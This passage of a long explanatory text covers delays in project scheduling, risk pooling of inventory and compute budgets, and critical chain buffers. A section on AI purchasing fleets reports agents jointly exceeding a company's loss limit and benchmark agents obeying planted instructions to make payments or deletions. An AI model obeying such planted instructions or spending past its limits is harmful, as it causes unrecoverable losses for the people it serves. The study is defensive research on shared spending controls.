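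Hiding early finishes raises the mean because it lengthens the short durations and leaves the long ones alone. It also lowers the variance. The larger and the smaller of *q* and *Y* add up to *q* + *Y*, which has the same variance as *Y* because *q* is fixed. As *Y* changes, the larger and the smaller value never move in opposite directions, so their separate variances can't add up to more than the variance of *Y*. *X* is the larger value, so its variance can't exceed that of *Y*. A manager who studies the records will therefore think that tasks take longer, and are more predictable, than they are.

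If *Y* is normally distributed and *q* is its mean, hiding early finishes adds 0.40 standard deviations to a task's average duration. Five such tasks in a row, each with a standard deviation of three days, finish about six days late on average. They would have an even chance of finishing on schedule if everyone handed over work as soon as it was done, but with hiding they do so only if none of the five overruns, which happens one time in 32.

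This calculation assumes that a worker who starts late still takes her full planned time. If she instead holds finished work only until its originally scheduled date, a quick job can make up for an earlier delay. The five tasks then finish about 3.9 days late on average, and on time in about a quarter of cases.

People do report some early finishes, so *Research Notes for Appendix A* also gives a general version in which a worker hides each early finish with a fixed probability. The mean still rises and the variance still falls, but by less. In the five-task example, hiding half of the early finishes would cause an average delay of three days.

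Local margins make the loss larger. Each of the four trades in the kitchen expects to need five days but asks for eight, which adds 12 days of margin to the plan. Suppose their real durations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two days. If every trade hands over as soon as it finishes, the renovation takes 20 days on average and exceeds the planned 32 about once in 700 times. If every trade hides its early finishes, the renovation never takes less than 32 days and takes longer about 24% of the time.

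### Waiting for the last input

Some tasks need several inputs before they can start. The cabinet fitter needs both a plastered wall and the cabinets, and has to wait for whichever comes last. Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT*, illustrates this with dice. One die shows 3.5 on average, but the higher of two dice averages about 4.5, and the highest of ten averages 5.8. Likewise, the expected finish of several parallel paths together is later than that of any one path, an effect schedulers call *merge bias*.

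The table shows the size of the effect for independent, normally distributed paths with the same expected finish and a standard deviation of three days.

| Paths that must finish | Average delay, in standard deviations | Average delay, in days | Chance of starting on schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 | 0.1% |

The delay in this example occurs because one late input holds up the next step, while an early one sits unused until the others arrive. This happens even though nobody hides anything or works slowly.

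Merge bias is large only when several paths are likely to finish at about the same time. If one of two paths is expected to finish two standard deviations before the other, the earlier path adds about 0.05 standard deviations to the average delay. A planner can remove most of the bias by starting the shorter path early, which is the purpose of feeding buffers in critical chain scheduling.

Planners have known about this problem since at least 1959, when the developers of the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) published their method for scheduling the US Navy's Polaris missile programme. PERT adds up the expected durations along the longest path and ignores the other paths, and its developers briefly admitted that the resulting dates were always too early. According to Ballesteros-Pérez, a 1964 review by MacCrimmon and Ryavec confirmed that PERT underestimates the mean duration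 and overestimates the variance unless one path is clearly the longest. Simulating the whole network corrects the error, but Ballesteros-Pérez writes that most professional construction schedulers hardly know of this method.

Managers also gain less from honest reporting when more inputs merge. With two inputs, hiding early finishes raises the average delay from 0.56 to 0.68 standard deviations. With ten, it makes almost no difference, because all ten are early only about one time in 1,000. A manager who wants people to report early finishes should therefore start with tasks that follow one another in a single chain.

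### Why the next task doesn't start early

Colin and Vanhoucke (2015) point out in *Empirical Perspective on Activity Durations for Project-Management Simulation Studies* that projects generally give workers no incentive to report an early finish. Workers may also have good reason to fear that reporting one will lead to a tighter deadline next time. For example, a worker might finish in seven days a type of task that takes ten days on average, with a standard deviation of three. If the manager then allows only seven days for each such task, the worker will miss the deadline about five times in six.

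Even if a worker reports an early finish, the next worker may be busy or still waiting for materials. *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) explains that practically every task in a large project needs some preparation. Its scheduling method gives each task a release date before which it can't start, and this date acts as an unofficial deadline for the tasks before it. Finishing before that deadline doesn't bring the next task forward.

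Letting the next task wait can be sensible, even when the previous one finishes early. Baker and Trietsch (2024), in *Research Notes for Chapter 19*, describe a 1976 model by Britney in which a planner sets each task's date by weighing the cost of finishing late against the cost of finishing early. Suppose an idle plastering crew costs a homeowner $600 a day, and each day that the kitchen waits for the crew costs her $200. The cheapest date to book the crew is one that the plumber has a 75% chance of meeting, since 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. The kitchen will usually be ready before the crew arrives, but booking the crew earlier to reduce that wait would cost her more on average.

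Contracts can have the same effect. A subcontractor who has agreed to start on the 15th may have another job until the 14th. At the end of the project, the customer may not want early delivery either. Trietsch and Baker's model assumes that a project finished early is still delivered on its due date, because the customer offers nothing extra for early delivery.

These causes need different remedies. A manager who promises never to use early finishes against people may get more honest reports, but the project won't finish any sooner if the next crew is on another site.

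### What a relay handover needs

In a relay race, the next runner is already moving when the baton arrives. Similarly, a project can use early finishes only if the next worker knows in advance when to be ready.

Suppose the five workers in the earlier example report early finishes honestly, but only once the work is done, and each successor needs two days to get ready. A task that finishes one day early saves nothing, and one that finishes three days early saves one day. On average, the project recovers about 0.45 of the 1.2 days it would otherwise lose on each task, and the chain still finishes almost four days late. If each worker could say two days ahead exactly when she would finish, the project could recover all 1.2 days. To give that notice, workers would have to keep updating their estimates of the time remaining, which are more useful here than reports of the percentage of work completed.

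The next worker also needs permission to drop other work at the handover, and the materials have to be there before the planned date. If the next worker is a subcontractor, the contract must allow an early start and probably pay for days on standby. All this costs money. A plasterer who stays available for the week when the plumber might finish is idle for part of it, so the project has replaced a margin of time with a margin of labour. This is probably worthwhile on the longest path, where each day saved brings the whole project forward, but it would be a waste on a path with a week to spare.

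### What project records show

If people hide early finishes, project records should contain many tasks that finished exactly on time and few that finished early. In *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core*, Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012) looked for this pattern in field data from several sources. They assumed that the ratio of a task's actual duration to its estimate follows a lognormal distribution, and that workers hide some of the early finishes.

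Their data included one group of nine projects and another of five. In the nine projects, no task finished early. According to Trietsch and Baker's summary, the team predicted each project's total task time from the records of the others in its group. Eight of the nine projects would have met the dates that this method gave a 90% chance of being met, but only one would have met the equivalent dates calculated with PERT's assumptions. Most of that improvement came from correcting estimates that were too optimistic, so it is only weak evidence that early finishes were hidden. The optimism could also partly explain why no task finished early.

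The records of the five projects were crude. *Research Notes for Appendix A* reports that all the estimates were in months and all but one of the actual durations were in whole weeks. It calls for further validation, preferably by other researchers.

Colin and Vanhoucke applied the same model to 24 projects with 1,881 tasks from a database at Ghent University. Only one project fitted a plain lognormal curve. Another 12 fitted after the researchers removed the tasks recorded as exactly on time and, in two cases, made further corrections. The remaining 11 did not fit.

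One of the projects that fitted the model was a commercial building planned to take 291 working days, which took 360. Of its 71 tasks, 14 finished early, 22 finished late and 35, or 49%, finished exactly on time. If all 35 were hidden early finishes, 49 tasks finished early, so each estimate had about a 69% chance of being long enough. But the project fitted the model only after the researchers removed all 35 on-time tasks and half of the late ones, and adjusted for rounding. That left 25 tasks, and a curve can fit a sample that small quite easily.

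Vanhoucke and Batselier (2019) ran the largest test so far, in *A Statistical Method for Estimating Activity Uncertainty Parameters to Improve Project Forecasting*. They began with 125 projects from the same database, mostly in construction, and excluded 28 that had no authentic time records. They excluded another 14 because every task in them had finished exactly on time, which they attribute to hidden earliness. That explanation would require estimates so generous that no task overran, and it seems at least as likely that somebody copied the plan into the records.

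The other 83 projects contained 5,068 tasks. To make the remaining tasks fit a lognormal curve, the researchers' method set aside 27% to 46% of the tasks in an average project, depending on the method's settings, all of them recorded as on time. These percentages don't measure how often people hid early finishes, because some tasks really do finish on time, as Vanhoucke and Batselier acknowledge. Others appear on time because of rounding. If a job planned for one week takes four days, a site that reports in weeks will still record it as one week.

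The share also depends on how the researchers group the tasks. When they first sorted each project's tasks by work package, risk or planned duration, they needed to set aside only about 10–23%. The share may have dropped partly because small groups pass the statistical test more easily, but mixing different kinds of task may also have made hidden earliness look more common than it was.

In *On the duration and cost variability of construction activities*, Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues analysed 5,697 tasks from 101 projects in the Ghent database and found that early and late tasks were about equally common. People on these projects must therefore have reported many of their early finishes. The paper concludes that tasks do not finish late on average and attributes late projects to the wide spread of durations and to merging.

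That conclusion is based on averages of the logarithm of actual over planned duration, so a task that takes half its planned time cancels out one that takes double. The mean duration can still exceed the plan, as in Bernhardsson's example. The typical standard deviation was at least 0.15 on the paper's base-10 log scale. If durations followed a lognormal distribution with that standard deviation and a median equal to the plan, the average task would take about 6% longer than planned, so the tasks themselves may explain some of the delay.

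These three studies share a database, so they don't independently confirm one another. They make it likely that some early finishes are hidden, but an organization can't use them to calculate how much time it loses this way. To do that, it would need to compare the date work actually finished, taken for instance from time stamps on files or deliveries, with the handover date.

### Tasks in the same project run late together

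The calculations above treat tasks as independent, but Trietsch and colleagues found that task durations within a project are usually correlated. They model this by multiplying the duration of every task in a project by the same factor, which differs between projects. A weak contractor or an optimistic estimator could produce such a factor.

The evidence is clearest in the group of five projects. If task durations were independent, each project's total should have been equally likely to fall at any percentile of its predicted distribution. Instead, two of the five totals were in the lowest 1% and one was in the highest 1%. Five projects is a small sample, but independent tasks would be very unlikely to produce this result.

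A long project needs a much larger safety margin when a shared factor affects all its tasks. Suppose a chain has 100 tasks, each with a mean of ten days and a standard deviation of three. If the tasks are independent, most of the variation cancels out, and a margin of about 38 days on top of the expected 1,000 gives a 90% chance of finishing in time. If there is also a shared factor with a standard deviation of 10%, the same chance requires a margin of about 134 days.

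Correlation also reduces merge bias, because parallel paths tend to run early or late together. With a correlation of 0.5, merging two equal paths adds 0.40 standard deviations to the expected finish time instead of 0.56. But this is little help to a manager who hopes to cover late tasks with time saved on early ones, because when many tasks run late, few finish early.

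## Risk pooling, the square-root law and correlated demand

*Risk pooling* means combining uncertain demands so that highs and lows partly cancel and a smaller margin suffices. Stock, money and computing time are easier to share than time saved on a project task, which is often lost because the next worker isn't ready or never hears about it. A depot can send boots that one shop didn't need to another shop, and an hour of computing time that one AI unit leaves unused is equally useful to another. How much smaller the margin can be depends on how many demands there are, how extreme they can get, and above all how often they are high at the same time.

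### Where the square root comes from

Suppose *n* units each have an uncertain need with a standard deviation of *s*. With a safety factor of *z*, their local margins total

*n* · *z* · *s*.

A pool has to cover only the units' total need. The variance of that total is the sum of the units' own variances, *s*² each, and the covariances between them. If *r* is the correlation between any two units' needs, each ordered pair of units contributes *r* × *s*², and there are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs. The variance of the total is therefore

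*n* · *s*² + *n*(*n* − 1) · *r* · *s*² = *n* · *s*² · (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The pool's margin is *z* times the square root of this:

*z* · *s* · √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

When needs are independent, *r* is zero and the margin is *z* · *s* · √*n*. The ten AI units in the earlier example can therefore replace their 329 hours of local margins with a pool of 329/√10, or about 104 hours.

| Correlation between units | Pool for ten units, in hours | Share of local margins, ten units | Share of local margins, 1,000 units |
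|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 32% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 109 | 33% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 143 | 44% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 61% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 244 | 74% | 71% |
| 1 | 329 | 100% | 100% |

At a correlation of 1, all units are high or low together and pooling saves nothing. At a lower positive correlation *r*, adding units helps less and less, because the pooled margin can't fall below √*r* times the sum of the local margins. For a fleet of 1,000 units, even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the pooled margin needed when demand is uncorrelated. Nobody would notice a correlation that small by comparing the records of two units, so a manager should watch how much the fleet's total varies.

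Negative correlation reduces the margin a pool needs. If one unit is busy exactly when another is idle, their total demand is constant and they need no shared margin.

One method of sizing project buffers uses the same square root. But the formula takes each unit's need as given, so it doesn't account for units that inflate their requests because they expect rationing.

### Which stock the law covers

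In *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, Eppen (1979) calculated how pooling stock affects expected costs. A newsboy has to buy papers before he knows how many he will sell, and loses money on both unsold papers and missed sales. Eppen assumed that demand is normally distributed and that the unit costs of unsold stock and missed sales are the same at every location. If demands are identical and uncorrelated, the expected cost of a central stock grows with the square root of the number of demands it serves.

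The best margin in this model follows the same formula as the date for booking the plastering crew. The two costs determine the best service level, so it is the same for a single unit and for a pool.

Maister (1976), in *Centralisation of Inventories and the "Square Root Law"*, stated a broader "square root law of locations", under which a firm's total inventory is proportional to the square root of the number of places where it stocks a product. Total inventory includes *cycle stock*, which a warehouse holds because deliveries arrive in batches. Das (1978), in *A Reappraisal of the Square Root Law*, objected that earlier authors had applied the law to safety stock, and doubted that it held for cycle stock.

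Cycle stock can also follow a square-root law, but for a reason unrelated to uncertainty. A firm that balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of holding goods will order an amount proportional to the square root of demand. A warehouse with four times the demand orders only twice as much at a time, so merging four equal warehouses halves the cycle stock.

According to Fleischmann (2016), in *The impact of the number of parallel warehouses on total inventory*, makers of consumer goods don't order this way. They send full trucks, because the calculated order is usually more than one truck can carry. In one of his examples, demand is 200 pallets a day, a truck carries 34 pallets, delivery takes two days and 95% of demand must be met from stock. His formulas give roughly the following results for merging 20 warehouses into one.

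| Stock, in pallets | Safety stock | Cycle stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 warehouses | 94 | 340 | 434 |
| One warehouse, by the square-root law | 21 | 76 | 97 |
| One warehouse with full trucks, independent demand | 53 | 17 | 70 |
| One warehouse with full trucks, correlation of 0.5 | 163 | 17 | 180 |

The safety stock falls less than the law predicts because the single warehouse needs a higher safety factor. Its demand varies more between order and delivery, but it may still run short by only 1.7 pallets per truckload. With a correlation of 0.5, merging the warehouses even raises the safety stock by about 70%. Total stock still falls a long way because, apart from safety stock, the single warehouse holds half a truckload on average, while the 20 warehouses together held ten.

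Compute budgets can also have cycle stock. If ten AI units each buy computing time in prepaid blocks, they would have ten partly used blocks at any time, while a central buyer would have one. That saving doesn't depend on whether the units' needs are correlated.

### What happened when companies merged warehouses

*An empirical examination of the assumptions of the Square Root Law* (Oeser and Romano, 2016) derived the conditions under which the law holds and checked them against four case studies and a sample of 280 German manufacturers and trading companies. Most of the companies didn't meet the conditions. They came closer to meeting those for cycle stock than those for safety stock, although writers had mainly applied the law to safety stock.

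*What's the penalty for using the Square Root Law of inventory centralisation?* (Oeser, 2019) compared the law's predictions with the results of 26 companies that had reduced their number of warehouses. The average error for total inventory was about 28%, though it varied widely between companies, and the law usually overestimated the savings. For example, the law predicts that a firm going from four warehouses to one will keep half of its stock. If that prediction is too low by 28% of the actual figure, the firm will keep 69%.

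This seems to conflict with Fleischmann's example, in which the law underestimates the reduction in inventory. The difference may come from how firms order. If every warehouse orders a week's demand at a time, the merged warehouse does too, and the cycle stock doesn't shrink. The 26 cases also come from a literature search, and firms probably publish their successes more often than their failures. The cases show that merging stocks can reduce inventory, but not how much of the reduction comes from risk pooling and how much from changes in ordering.

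### Extreme demand

Pooling becomes less valuable as demands become more positively dependent. Corbett and Rajaram (2011), in *Aggregation Of Uncertainty And Multivariate Dependence*, kept the distribution of demand at each site fixed and varied only the dependence between sites. For broad classes of distributions, not just the normal, stronger positive dependence made total demand more variable and the central stock more expensive. The result gives only the direction of the effect, so a planner still needs a model of demand to calculate its size.

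The square root itself fails when demand has a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that demand exceeds *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^*a* for large *x*. If *a* is below 2, the variance is infinite and the usual formula has no standard deviation to work with. Bimpikis and Markakis prove that for one family of such distributions, with *a* between 1 and 2, pooling *n* independent demands divides both the safety stock and the expected cost by

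*n*^((*a* − 1)/*a*).

The total of *n* such demands varies in proportion to *n*^(1/*a*), which grows faster than √*n*. One enormous demand dominates the total, and low demand elsewhere is not enough to offset it. At *a* = 1.5, pooling ten sites cuts the reserve needed by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3.2, and as *a* approaches 1 the benefit disappears.

Even this may be too generous. When Bimpikis and Markakis simulated ten sites whose demand followed a simple power law with *a* = 1.5, pooling cut costs by a factor of only 1.6. The factor was 1.9 for log-normal demand, which has a finite variance, and 2.8 for exponential demand with the same variance. A planner who knows only the standard deviation therefore can't predict the saving.

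Some real demand looks this extreme. Bimpikis and Markakis fitted an *a* of about 1.4 to a year's sales of 626 similar sneakers at a North American retailer, and cite an estimate of 1.2 for books on Amazon. But these figures describe differences between products, while a warehouse manager usually faces changes in demand for a single product over time. The figures are most relevant to someone stocking a new product who doesn't yet know whether it will be a hit.

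A central contingency fund for IT projects faces a similar problem, given the extreme cost overruns that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. Demand from AI agents may be less extreme because most agents have a usage limit, but a limit helps less than one might expect. In a simulation with 50 sites, an *a* of 1.5 and a mean demand of 100, ruling out demands above 150 raised the benefit of pooling from a factor of 2.5 to 3.0, compared with 7.1 for normally distributed demand.

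### When the pool should be larger than the separate stocks

Gerchak and Mossman (1992) used a simple example in *On the Effect of Demand Randomness on Inventories and Costs* to show that pooling might not reduce inventory. Yang and Schrage (2009) found in *Conditions that cause risk pooling to increase inventory* that the best pooled stock can exceed the total of the separate stocks for any demand distribution with a long right tail.

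Suppose two shops each sell 100 units on average, and their demand follows an exponential distribution, where larger amounts are steadily rarer. For a 60% chance of meeting its demand, each shop needs about 92 units, or 183 for the two. If they share their stock, they need 202 units for the same 60% chance. For a 95% chance, they need 599 units separately and 474 together. Pooling reduces the stock they need only when the target chance is above about 72%.

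At the 60% level, each shop holds less than its average demand, because demand in a typical period is below average. The combined demand of both shops is less skewed, so its typical value is closer to the average of 200, and the joint stock has to be larger than the two separate stocks combined. For normally distributed demand, *A Copula Approach to Inventory Pooling Problems with Newsvendor Products* (Aydın, Guler and Kayış, 2012) gives exactly 50% as the service level at which pooling switches from increasing total stock to reducing it.

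An organization that funds every unit at its median need could therefore see its total budget rise if it pools the funds and keeps the same 50% chance of having enough. It would still gain from pooling. Gerchak and He (2001) point out in *On the Relation Between the Benefits of Risk Pooling and the Variability of Demand* that it could keep the same total and do at least as well, so the best pooled stock can't cost more. At service levels of 90% or 95%, pooling independent demands normally reduces the stock, unless the tail is so heavy that demand has no finite average.

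### Distance and failure

Eppen's model also assumes that serving a local demand from the centre costs nothing extra. Fleischmann notes that delivering small orders to customers is the most expensive part of transport in distribution networks, and that having fewer warehouses makes these trips longer. A central reserve may also respond too slowly. If an AI unit loses its work when its allowance runs out, and the centre takes an hour to approve more, the unit needs enough local margin to keep running for that hour.

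Pooling stock at one site makes losses from site failures more variable. If each site has a 2% chance of being out of action in any month, independently of the others, the average loss is 2% of the stock whether it is held at one site or split equally among ten. But a failure at the single site affects all the stock, while a failure among the ten usually affects a tenth of it. The standard deviation of the share lost is 14% for one site and 4.4% for ten. Splitting the stock therefore reduces the variability of these losses by the same square-root factor by which pooling reduces the variability of demand.

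Extra stock at the central site cannot raise its service level above 98%. An organization that needs 99% has to hold some of the reserve elsewhere, but it needn't go back to local margins. A reserve spread across sites is still pooled if every unit can draw on it. In the example with ten AI units, two full copies of the 104-hour reserve in separate data centres would total 208 hours, well below the 329 hours of local margins.

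The accounting system is another possible point of failure. If agents on different machines share one strict spending limit, the machines must coordinate before each purchase that might exceed it. When the connection between them breaks, the system must either refuse such purchases or risk spending the same money twice.

### Copies of one model

Ten shops in different towns have different customers, but ten AI units may be copies of the same model, use the same tools and read the same news. If a tool breaks and they all retry their work, their compute use will rise at the same time.

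Experiments with AI models give some idea of how strong the correlation might be. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) describes a repeated game in which 11 agents each pick one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Even though agents lose by acting alike, the choices of those running Gemini 3.1 Pro had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while the correlation for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was near zero. If demand were as correlated as the Pro agents' choices, a pool for ten units would need 180 to 188 hours instead of 104.

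Mixing different models may not solve the problem. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of their orders that the gap between price and true value couldn't explain. Averaging over any number of models could only roughly halve this part's variance, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models. More capable models were more strongly correlated, and whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference.

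Both studies measured decisions, not compute use, so their correlations are only a rough guide to how correlated compute use would be. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model before comparing models, which removes much of the random variation that would make separate agents differ. Their models also all faced identical scenarios, whereas units with different tasks would have less in common.

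Agents may also imitate one another, but the evidence is mixed. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people did. In the 13 song-recommendation experiments in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents were generally more prone to herding than a human benchmark. Keeping an organization's agents from seeing one another doesn't rule out correlated demand, because a broken tool still affects them all.

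A shared trigger of this kind can require a larger margin than the one calculated from the correlation. Suppose the ten units have independent needs, averaging 100 hours each, in nine months out of ten. In the tenth, a trigger adds 50 hours to every unit's need. Over all months, the correlation between two units is 0.36, and the formula gives a pooled margin of 268 hours. The pool actually needs about 450 hours above average to reach a 95% service level, because trigger months make up 10% of all months and the margin must cover about half of them. Local margins would total about 471 hours, so pooling saves almost nothing. A manager whose records contain only ordinary months would find no correlation, hold a margin of 104 hours and run about 400 hours short when the trigger comes.

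### A fleet that buys all at once

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a trigger of this kind in a company with 50 purchasing agents, each of which manages one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company is willing to risk $250,000 a day in losses that cancellations and refunds would not recover. A supplier's price alert then gives every agent a good reason to buy immediately, and for a short time each becomes 100 times as likely to propose a purchase.

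When the simulation checked only each agent's own limits, it approved every purchase. The fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, spending 2.4 times the limit on average. With 1,000 agents and the same company limit, it spent 48 times the limit. The set-up partly explains this, because 50 agents with $50,000 each can spend ten times the company's limit in one round.

The proposed remedy is a shared budget. Before each purchase, software outside the agents' control charges a cautious estimate of the possible loss to a common account, and it refuses the purchase if the account would go over its limit. With this check, no run exceeded the limit, and actual losses averaged 48% of it. But the budget allowed only 14% of the purchases that agents proposed during the burst. That rate can be acceptable for a cap on losses, but it would be too low for a reserve meant to meet the agents'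 needs.

The shared budget also failed when the trigger affected the size of the losses. The software estimated the loss on each purchase separately and added the estimates. In one test, the trigger reduced the share of money the company could recover, from 75% to 25%. The fleet then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the account still showed it as safe. Raising the charges after detecting the trigger helped only if the software reacted almost immediately. With a delay of a tenth of the burst, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit, and a delay of a fifth made the detector useless.

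Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to see whether real agents behave this similarly. In one benchmark, agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same outside action, such as a payment or a deletion. The instructions were attacks designed to make agents do this, so ordinary news should produce less agreement, but the result is still strong evidence that separate tasks don't make agents independent.

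A shared budget also lets one unit use up what the others need. When one group of agents in the simulation went out of control, a well-behaved group sharing its budget could complete only 48% of its work. After the researchers limited each group to 60% of the shared budget, the well-behaved group completed 89%, and the fleet stayed within the company's limit.

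## How critical chain scheduling moves margins into shared buffers

A project can pool its safety margins as a warehouse pools stock, provided that the next task starts early when one finishes early. Critical chain scheduling, the method in Goldratt's novel, combines a shared time buffer with working rules meant to make this happen.

### Cutting the estimates

The planner first replaces each safe estimate with one that has about a 50% chance of being enough. This removes the spare time that people might otherwise use up by working slowly or starting late. The *Senior Managers’ and Project Managers’ Guide to Critical Chain* (2024), from the UK's Association for Project Management, gives a quick method of halving each estimate and putting a quarter of the original into a buffer at the end of the project. It also suggests asking how long the task would take with no interruptions and everything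 to hand. That figure is probably below the median, so the buffer has to cover more.

Halving a task estimate fails when the estimate contains little margin. TOCICO's *2nd edition CC terms*, a glossary from the body that certifies practitioners of Goldratt's methods, warns that some durations are fixed. Paint takes the same time to dry whatever the plan allows. PMI's *Five behaviors that can reduce schedule risk* calls the halving rule one of the most contentious parts of the method, because many project managers don't believe that 40–50% of their estimates is safety. Many software estimates will contain less safety than that.

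People may also learn to inflate estimates they know the planner will halve. Pinto (1999), in *Some constraints on the theory of constraints*, quotes a consultant's warning that people will stop giving serious estimates if managers don't take them seriously. Suppose five workers would each honestly ask for 20 days but now ask for 40. After the planner halves these estimates, the plan has 100 days of work and a 50-day buffer, so it is 50 days longer than if the planner had accepted the honest estimates.

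Advocates reply that people have no reason to pad if nobody penalises them for exceeding an estimate. TOCICO treats halving as a temporary step until people are comfortable giving 50% estimates themselves. Patrick (2001), in *Buffering against risk*, asks for two estimates from the start, a safe one and an "aggressive but achievable" one. Someone who inflates only the safe figure lengthens the shared buffer but gets no extra time for her own task. All of this depends on trust, because a manager who blames someone for taking 13 days on a task estimated at ten will probably get padded estimates next time.

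### Finding the longest chain

The planner next finds the *critical chain*, the sequence of tasks that determines the length of the project. It is the longest sequence once both task order and shared resources are counted. Shared resources matter because one electrician can't wire a kitchen and a garage at the same time, even though neither job depends on the other. To find the chain, the planner schedules every task as late as possible, then moves some earlier wherever two need the same person at the same time.

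Finding the shortest schedule and its critical chain is difficult even for software. Herroelen, Leus and Demeulemeester (2001), in *Critical Chain Project Scheduling*, tried several programs on a project with seven tasks and five workers. One program found the shortest possible schedule, which takes seven periods, but another produced a schedule of eight periods and Microsoft Project produced one of nine. The programs also identified different critical chains. If the buffer is half the length of the chain, rounded up, a planner would promise delivery in 11, 12 or 14 periods, depending on the software.

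Goldratt's novel plays down this problem, claiming that the choice of schedule changes the project's length by less than half the project buffer. In this example the largest difference is two periods, exactly half of the shortest schedule's four-period buffer. The buffer could absorb that difference, but a firm that promises 14 periods may lose the contract to one that promises 11.

### Sizing the project buffer

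Suppose the critical chain has five tasks, each with a safe estimate of 20 days and a median of 10. A plan using the safe estimates takes 100 days. Cutting them to the medians leaves 50 days of work, and the half-the-chain rule adds a project buffer of 25, for a total of 75 days.

A second rule uses the gap between the two estimates for each task. The planner squares these gaps, adds them up and takes the square root:

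√(5 × 10²) ≈ 22 days.

This plan takes about 72 days. The two rules differ more on longer chains, because the half-the-chain buffer grows in proportion to the length of the chain and the other buffer grows with the square root of the number of tasks. With twenty such tasks, the buffers are 100 and 45 days. Herroelen and Leus point out that the half-the-chain rule could give a two-year project a year-long buffer. Their simulations of 110 test projects confirmed that the rule can seriously overestimate the time needed.

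One weakness of the root-of-squares rule is that its usual justification assumes a safe estimate, with a 90% chance of being enough, is two standard deviations above the mean. The rule would then give a buffer of two standard deviations for the whole chain. But Herroelen and Leus calculate that for lognormal durations the gap between the safe estimate and the mean is typically between 0.05 and 1.5 standard deviations. In the five-task example, the gap is 1.25 standard deviations if durations are lognormal and the safe estimates have a 90% chance of being enough.

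The median also understates how long the work takes on average. In the example, each task takes an average of 11.6 days, so twenty tasks take an average of 232 days rather than 200. Expected delays alone use 32 days of the 45-day buffer. The table compares the two rules with the buffer a project would need for a 90% chance of finishing on time.

| Days | Five tasks | Twenty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Padded plan | 100 | 400 |
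| Work at median estimates | 50 | 200 |
| Half-the-chain buffer | 25 | 100 |
| Root-of-squares buffer | 22 | 45 |
| Buffer needed for 90%, independent tasks | 28 | 71 |
| Buffer needed for 90%, correlation of 0.3 | 37 | 134 |

With twenty independent tasks, the 45-day buffer is enough only about 69% of the time. A planner can correct much of this shortfall by using mean task durations, as Herroelen and Leus recommend. The twenty tasks then have 232 days of work and a root-of-squares buffer of 38 days, which together give about an 89% chance of finishing on time. *Schedule and cost buffer sizing* (Leach, 2003), which supports the method, recommends buffers that allow for both variation and the tendency of projects to overrun their estimates.

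The root-of-squares rule also assumes that delays are independent, but tasks in the same project often run late together. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty tasks need a buffer of 134 days, which is three times what the rule provides and more than even the cruder half-the-chain rule provides. The cruder rule therefore gives some accidental protection against shared causes of delay. A planner can choose between the rules by checking how much the total length of past projects varied.

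Splitting the buffer also makes it less efficient. APM advises dividing long projects into phases of three to six months, but if a planner divides the twenty tasks into four phases and gives each its own root-of-squares buffer, the buffers total 89 days instead of 45.

### Where the saving comes from

If every worker in the padded plan takes at least the full 20 days, the project finishes within 100 days only if none of the five tasks overruns. The chance of that is 59% if the tasks are independent. In the 75-day plan, if everyone hands over work as soon as it is done, the project finishes on time about seven times in eight.

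The shared buffer doesn't produce this gain by itself. If workers on the padded plan also handed over early, they would finish in 58 days on average and exceed 100 days in only about 1 in 100 projects. Cutting the estimates still helps when people hide early finishes, because they hold finished work for less time. If everyone on the 75-day plan takes at least the scheduled ten days, the project takes 66 days on average, compared with 103 for the padded plan.

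### Protecting the chain from other work

To counter merge bias, the planner places a *feeding buffer* where each side chain joins the critical chain. The buffer is usually half as long as the side chain, and the side chain starts earlier by the length of the buffer.

Starting a side chain earlier to make room for a buffer can create a new conflict over people or equipment. In one example from Herroelen and colleagues, a planner adds three feeding buffers to a 17-period project by starting the side chains earlier. The tasks then compete for the same resource, and the project becomes almost 50% longer. When the researchers instead treated the buffers as tasks and rescheduled all the work outside the critical chain, the project fit within the original 17 periods.

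Feeding buffers can also fail without warning. In another of their examples, three tasks need the same resource, and the third is on the critical chain. A small delay to the first holds up the second, which holds up the third. The two feeding buffers have lost too little time to concern anyone, but the critical chain is already late. Spare time on a side chain is little help when the critical task is waiting for a person or machine.

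Wilkens (2000), in *Critical path, or chain, or both?*, calls feeding buffers "a pain in the neck to manage", because planners must move and resize them whenever the plan changes. Wilkens prefers to track float, the time that a task can slip without delaying others, which ordinary scheduling software already calculates. But float is whatever time is left over, so there may be none at an important junction, whereas planners can choose how much protection a feeding buffer provides there.

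The method also has *resource buffers*, which are usually warnings and add no time to the schedule. *Analysis of resource buffer management in critical chain scheduling* (Tukel and Rom, 2006) describes Goldratt's suggestion of sending reminders from a week before a critical task until it starts, so that the next worker can be ready if the previous one finishes early. This works less well for someone with critical tasks in several projects, who still has to decide which to do first. Herroelen and Leus object that if she drops a half-finished job when a reminder comes, she is multitasking, which the method is supposed to prevent. Tukel and Rom also report Patrick's suggestion that the warnings may be unnecessary because the other buffers absorb such delays. Relying on those buffers protects the promised date but uses up time that a warning might have saved.

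### Working without task dates

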